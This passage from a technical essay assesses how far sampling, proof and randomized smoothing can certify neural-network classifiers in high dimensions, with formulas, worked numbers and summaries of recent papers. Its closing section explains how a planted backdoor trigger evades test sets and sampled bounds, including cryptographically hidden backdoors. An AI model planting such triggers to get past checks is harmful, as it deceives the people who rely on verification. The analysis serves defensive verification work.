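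A prover can cover the input space with boxes instead of points. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) splits the space along the suspected boundary between safe and unsafe outputs, then uses bound propagation to try to prove each box entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The inputs are Gaussian, so the probability of each box is easy to compute. Adding up the proved boxes gives bounds on the probability of a safe output that hold with certainty, with no δ. The undecided boxes held between 1.5% and 7.6% of the probability for nine aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, and between 8% and 65% for rocket-landing networks with nine inputs. The two results are not perfectly comparable, because the method abandoned boxes below 0.001% of the probability for the aircraft and below 0.1% for the rocket.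 Li and colleagues acknowledge that the curse of dimensionality remains in the worst case.

Random testing avoids the problem because it estimates a single proportion. It doesn't need a test point near any particular input, just as a poll of 1,000 voters doesn't need to include anyone from most towns.

### How a tiny error region can be close to most inputs

Suppose each input consists of d independent standard normal values, and let A be the set of inputs on which the classifier errs. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which mathematicians proved in the 1970s, gives a lower limit on how many inputs lie near A:

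Pr( x lies within distance r of A ) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹( Pr(A) ) + r ),

where Φ(z) is again the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For an error rate of 0.1%, Φ⁻¹(0.001) is −3.09. At r = 3.09 the right side is Φ(0), so at least half of all inputs lie within 3.09 of an error, whatever the shape of the error region.

The dimension d does not appear in the formula, but it determines how large a distance of 3.09 is relative to a typical input, which has length of about √d. For a single variable, 3.09 is a very large change. For 3,072 variables, the typical length is about 55, and a step of 3.09 spread evenly across them changes each value by about 0.06 standard deviations.

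| True error rate | Distance that reaches an error from half of all inputs | From 99% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 4.65 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 5.42 |
| One in a million | 4.75 | 7.08 |
| One in a billion | 6.00 | 8.32 |

The distances are upper limits, and an irregular error region can be much closer. Cutting the error rate from 0.1% to one in a billion less than doubles the distances. For at most 1% of inputs to lie within 3.09 of an error, the error rate can be no higher than about 3 in 100 million. Certifying that rate takes about 100 million labelled inputs, all classified correctly. Even then, the error region could be shaped so that more than 1% of inputs lie within 3.09 of it.

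Random testing does not reveal the problem. The error region that lies farthest from other inputs is a half-space, in which the classifier errs whenever one particular weighted sum of the input values exceeds 3.09. Random noise of length 3.09 is usually almost perpendicular to the direction of the half-space, so adding it to every input raises the error rate only from 0.100% to 0.102%. An attacker who can calculate that direction can produce an error from half of all inputs with a step of the same length.

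For inputs spread uniformly over a cube with sides of length 1, the corresponding distance is smaller. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proves an inequality that puts half of all points in the cube within 1.23 of any region with 0.1% of the volume. That distance is short in 3,072 dimensions, where the cube's diagonal is 55. For the helicopter the diagonal is 5.4, and a change of 1.23 could take one variable from its lowest value past its highest. The geometry is therefore a serious concern for image classifiers but a minor one for most reachability networks.

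### Whether adversarial examples are inevitable

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the classifier's answer changes. Shafahi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, no classifier can avoid them, not even a perfect one. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. A random input from this class is misclassified, or has a differently labelled point within distance r, with probability at least

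1 − U × exp( −π r² ) / ( 2π r ),

where U is the highest density of the class relative to a uniform spread. The proof follows from the cube inequality. The points that carry some other label fill at least half the cube, so nearly every point lies close to one of them. The few remaining points have little volume, and U limits how much of the class can sit there. If ten classes each fill a tenth of the cube evenly, U is 10, and the probability is 93% at r = 1 and 99.9% at r = 1.5.

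In the theorem, any change of label counts as adversarial. If the true classes touch, some of these changes are correct, since a state just inside the safe region has unsafe neighbours.

The more damaging objection is that U may be enormous for real images. Almost every point in the cube of possible pixel values looks like static, and if a class occupies only a tiny part of the cube, U is so large that the formula gives a probability below zero. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrects the exponent in the published formula and measures how small that part is. It fits a box as tightly as possible around the images of a class, aligned with the directions in which they vary most, and writes the box's volume as exp(−λd). For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average λ was 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels, which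 is a volume of about 10^−1,067, and 2.91 at 96 × 96. For the formula to be informative, λ would have to be below π times the mean squared change per value, or about 0.0003 for the attacks studied in the paper.

These volumes are rough estimates. Each class of seeds had only 300 photographs, expanded to 30,000 with flips, rotations, crops and filters, so the box may miss much of what seeds can look like. The gap between 0.8 and 0.0003 is too large for this to matter much. The proof that robust classifiers are impossible no longer applies when the volume is small, but this does not guarantee that one exists. A robust classifier also requires the classes to be far enough apart, and nobody has a practical way to check that for natural images.

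The experiments in the same paper are evidence against its objection to the theory. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the same pictures to four sizes and trained 192 networks, some with defences against attack. For each network, they found the mean squared change per colour value that was enough to flip 90% of its correct answers. From 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, this change fell about sixfold for the most robust networks on photographs of food, and about 23-fold when the task was to identify which AI generator had made a picture.

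The total distance to an error rose with picture size, because a larger picture has more values to change. It went from about 2.0 to 5.2 for food and from 0.9 to 1.2 for the generators. The typical length of a picture grew 6.25-fold over the same range, so errors came closer relative to the size of the input. They did so more slowly than they would have if the distance had stayed fixed, as in the Gaussian case. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

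### Data with fewer effective dimensions

Images and physical states often depend on far fewer quantities than the number of values used to record them. Photographs of a car taken at one spot, for example, may vary only with the car's position, its angle and the light. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, treat such data as lying on a low-dimensional surface in a high-dimensional space. The number of samples needed to cover the surface grows exponentially with the surface's dimension, not with that of the surrounding space, which helps explain why learning works on images.

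Low-dimensional structure in the data does not remove adversarial examples, because an attacker can move inputs off the surface on which the data lie. For example, a grid of samples on a flat two-dimensional sheet in 3,072 dimensions can be dense enough that balls of radius r around the samples cover the whole sheet. By Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's formula, those balls cover at most 0.1% of the volume within r of the sheet. A classifier that is correct only inside the balls may therefore be wrong in almost all of that volume.

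If D puts all its probability on the sheet, the test-set bound does not cover errors off the sheet, because those points have probability zero. A classifier with a true error rate of zero may therefore be wrong a short distance from every input drawn from D.

### How density-ratio weights collapse

The correction for a changed input distribution, which weights each test input by the ratio of its deployment density to its test density, also becomes less effective as the number of input variables d grows. Suppose the variables are independent and standard normal in the test, and deployment only shifts each mean by 0.1 standard deviations. The effective sample size is then the number of test inputs divided by the mean squared weight, which is exp(0.01 × d).

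| Shifted variables | Sample size divided by | Effective size of 10,000 labelled inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 9,048 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 3,679 |
| 1,000 | 22,026 | 0.45 |
| 3,072 | 2.2 × 10^13 | below one billionth |

An engineer who plotted each variable separately would barely notice such a shift. But 1,000 small shifts add up to 3.16 standard deviations along one direction. Half of the deployment inputs lie beyond a point that only about 8 in 10,000 test inputs reach, and these few test inputs receive most of the weight. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 89%, so adding it to the error bound is useless too.

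The engineer can compute the weights from a few features instead of all the variables. Compressing the inputs to 32 dimensions, as Leong did for one guardrail, would reduce the divisor to 1.4 if each compressed feature shifted by 0.1. Using features is valid only if the classifier is equally likely to misclassify inputs with the same features before and after the shift. Labelling fresh deployment inputs avoids this problem because it needs no weights.

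### Checking a neighbourhood around each sampled input

An engineer can combine sampling with proof by fixing a radius, drawing inputs from D, and running a verifier on each to check whether the classifier's label stays the same everywhere within the radius. Each check has a yes-or-no outcome, so the Clopper–Pearson bound applies. If the verifier proves that the label stays the same around each of 299 sampled inputs, then with 95% confidence at most 1% of inputs from D have a differently labelled point within the radius.

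The sample size is again the same in every dimension, but the individual checks become harder as the dimension grows. Proving that a neural network's label is constant over a neighbourhood is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and a check that runs out of time has to count as a failure. A constant label can also be wrong. For example, a classifier that labels every input safe passes every check. Counting an input as a success only if the oracle also confirms its label rules out wrong labels at the sampled point, but not at its neighbours, whose true labels may differ.

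The simple version requires fixing the radius in advance. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee that holds for all radii and all levels of classifier confidence at once. The method reduces each input to two numbers, the classifier's confidence and the distance to the nearest differently labelled point. Counterexamples to the claim "answers with confidence at least κ are stable up to distance ρ" fall in a rectangular corner of the plane of these two numbers. The set of all such corners has VC dimension 2, however many variables the input has.

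An ε-net is a sample with at least one point in every corner whose probability is ε or more. If a corner contains none of the sampled points, its probability is therefore below ε. A random sample of size s is an ε-net with probability at least 1 − δ if

s ≥ ( 2 / (ε × ln 2) ) × ( ln(1/δ) + 2 × ln(2s) − ln( 1 − exp(−sε/8) ) ).

For ε = 0.01% and δ = 0.5% this gives 989,534 inputs. Verifying a single pair of κ and ρ, fixed in advance, would take only about 53,000 checks without a failure. With the larger sample, the engineer can choose any confidence level and read off the smallest distance among the sampled inputs classified with at least that confidence.

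The guarantee is weaker than it looks from ε = 0.01%, because ε is the joint probability that an answer is both confident and unstable, like the joint false-negative probability. Blohm and colleagues want the share of unstable answers among confident ones, so they divide ε by 1%, the smallest share of confident answers they allow. At most 1% of answers at a given confidence level are then less stable than the table lists, with total δ = 1%.

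Blohm and colleagues ran the procedure 230 times on 40 image classifiers with up to 9.5 million parameters and compared the results with 10,000 test images. The guarantee held on the test images in 211 runs. At least 11 of the 19 exceptions came from a few splits of the data, and they suspect that the sampling distribution did not match the real one. They did not have a million new images, so they added random noise to validation images, and the guarantee strictly covers only that mixture. Their theorem shows that a total variation distance of 0.1% between the sampling distribution and the real one raises the 1% limit to 12%, and a distance of 0.5% makes it vacuous.

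The result also depends on the local check. For the largest networks, Blohm and colleagues used a gradient-based attack, which gives only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, since a better attack might find a closer one. The certificate then means that this attack rarely succeeds within the stated distance. Their proof-based check gives a true lower limit, but they used it only on two networks for handwritten digits. The larger had about 1.7 million parameters, and checking it on 31,635 images took about four hours.

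### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing makes the local check cheap by changing the classifier. Given a classifier f, the smoothed classifier g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value, many times over, and returns the label that f gives most often. If f gives that label with probability p > 50%, then g returns the same label everywhere within the radius

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

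If a set of outcomes has probability p under a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, it still has probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) after the Gaussian's centre moves by a distance r. When p is the probability of the majority class, that class keeps its majority as long as this bound stays above one half. The bound holds for any classifier f, including a network of any size.

Nobody can compute p exactly, so the engineer replaces it with a Clopper–Pearson lower bound from n noisy copies of the input. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, give 10,000 to 100,000 copies per input as the usual number. Even if every copy receives the same label, n limits the radius. With δ = 0.1%:

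| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |

Using fewer copies reduces the certified radius less when the copies receive different labels. If 90% of them receive the majority label, 1,000 copies give a certified radius of 1.11σ and 100,000 give 1.26σ. Seferis and colleagues found that cutting the number of copies by a factor of 10 to 100 commonly shrinks the radius by about 20%.

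The engineer can bound the share of inputs with at least a given radius by certifying a random sample of inputs. With 299 inputs and 100,000 copies each, f runs about 30 million times. Each certificate may be false with probability 0.1%, which raises the bound only slightly. If the share of reported failures is at most ε, the true share is at most ε/(1 − 0.001), so a bound of 1% becomes 1.001%.

The guarantee holds for g, not f, so the deployed monitor has to run g, with its noise, which is a burden for a monitor valued for answering in one millisecond. The noise also lowers accuracy, which limits how large σ can be. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 copies, the largest radius is 0.95 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. In a 32 × 32 picture, this radius allows every value to change by about four brightness steps out of 255. In a 400 × 400 picture, it allows a change of about a third of a step. Larger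 pictures can probably tolerate more noise, which would offset part of the loss.

Smoothing can also mislead when several different outputs are reasonable. For example, a model may predict that another car will either turn now or wait, and the average of the two is a path no driver would take. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) proposes grouping the noisy predictions and smoothing each group separately. In a quadrotor control task, this cut collisions by 90% compared with the best earlier smoothing method.

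### Sampled bounds on a network's outputs

Some requirements concern a number the network outputs, such as a steering angle, rather than a label. In *SAVER*, Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues (2024) test whether a network's output stays inside a given set with a stated probability when the input is random. If it does not, they compute how far the set must grow. For a probability of 99.9% and δ = 0.1%, they need 3,800,452 samples if they estimate the whole distribution of distances from the set, and 12,510 if they take only the largest sampled distance. Even 12,510 is more than necessary, because the zero-error formula gives 6,905 and remains valid when the engineer sets the limit at the largest sampled distance.

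One example is a small aircraft that steers along a runway by camera, with noise added to every image. It had to be within 1 metre of the centreline after 100 metres with 90% probability. In 381 simulations, which took two hours, it did not meet this requirement. The distribution rule widened the limit to 1.9 metres, and the largest-distance rule widened it to 2.25 metres. The distribution rule allows an error of 10 percentage points in the estimated distribution, so the 381 simulations support the 1.9-metre limit only at 80% probability, not the required 90%.

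In *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) add random sampling to a common method of verifying neural networks. The method bounds a network's output over a box of inputs by finding the range of values each neuron can receive, then replacing the neuron's curved or kinked response with straight lines that are valid over that range. Errors in the ranges accumulate from layer to layer. In a toy network with two inputs, the true output runs from −33.0 to 18.9, but simple interval arithmetic gives −56 to 32 and a leading verifier gives −42 to 24.3. Marzari and colleagues instead take each neuron's range from random points in the box, which makes the ranges narrower and the final bounds tighter. They could certify perturbations up to 3.31 times as large as an earlier probabilistic method could.

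An output range estimated from samples may miss part of the true range. The basic guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − R^n, the range from n samples contains the output for at least a fraction R of the input box. For R = 99% and 99% confidence, this formula gives 459 samples. But the formula is exact only for a single limit, and a range has both a lower and an upper limit. With 459 samples, the chance that the range misses the output for more than 1% of the box is 5.6%, and reducing that chance to 1% takes 662 samples.

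In high dimensions, sampling can miss most of a neuron's range. A neuron that adds up 3,072 inputs, each between −1 and 1, has a true range of −3,072 to 3,072. If the inputs are drawn uniformly at random, the sum has a standard deviation of 32, so a million samples typically reach only about ±160, a twentieth of the true range. The sampled range holds for nearly all of the input box by volume, but an attacker who sets every input to 1 gets a sum far outside it. Marzari and colleagues use extreme value theory to bound how far the true minimum can lie below the sampled one. For this neuron, such a bound would have to extrapolate by a factor of about 20. Sampled ranges are therefore good evidence of robustness to random disturbances but much weaker evidence of robustness to an adversary.

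### Errors that someone has planted

A backdoor is an error that someone deliberately builds into a classifier for inputs that carry a secret trigger. High-dimensional inputs make backdoors easy to hide. Suppose the trigger is a fixed pattern in the last binary digit of 40 of a picture's 3,072 values. A random picture has about a one in a trillion chance of carrying it, so the chance that it appears anywhere in a million test pictures is about one in a million. If the values run from 0 to 1, adding the pattern to any picture changes it by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.025.

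The test-set bound still holds for such a classifier, but it does not cover inputs chosen by someone who knows the trigger. Output ranges estimated from samples miss the trigger for the same reason the test set does.

Local checks can do better, depending on how they search. A proof that the label is constant within a radius of 0.025 rules out this trigger around every input it covers. An attack that follows gradients may well find nothing, since a network can respond to the exact pattern but not to similar ones. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to use a digital signature scheme to plant a backdoor that lets small changes to any input switch its label. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who can only query the original and altered classifiers cannot feasibly find an input on which they differ. A proof tool would have to analyze the signature check and would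 probably run out of time.

Randomized smoothing's guarantee holds against such triggers within the certified radius, because its theorem makes no assumption about f. The noise scrambles a pattern in the last binary digits. If a trigger were strong enough to survive the noise, f would label the noisy copies differently and the certified radius would shrink. Neither smoothing nor local proof covers a trigger that changes the input by more than the radius, such as a sticker on a road sign.
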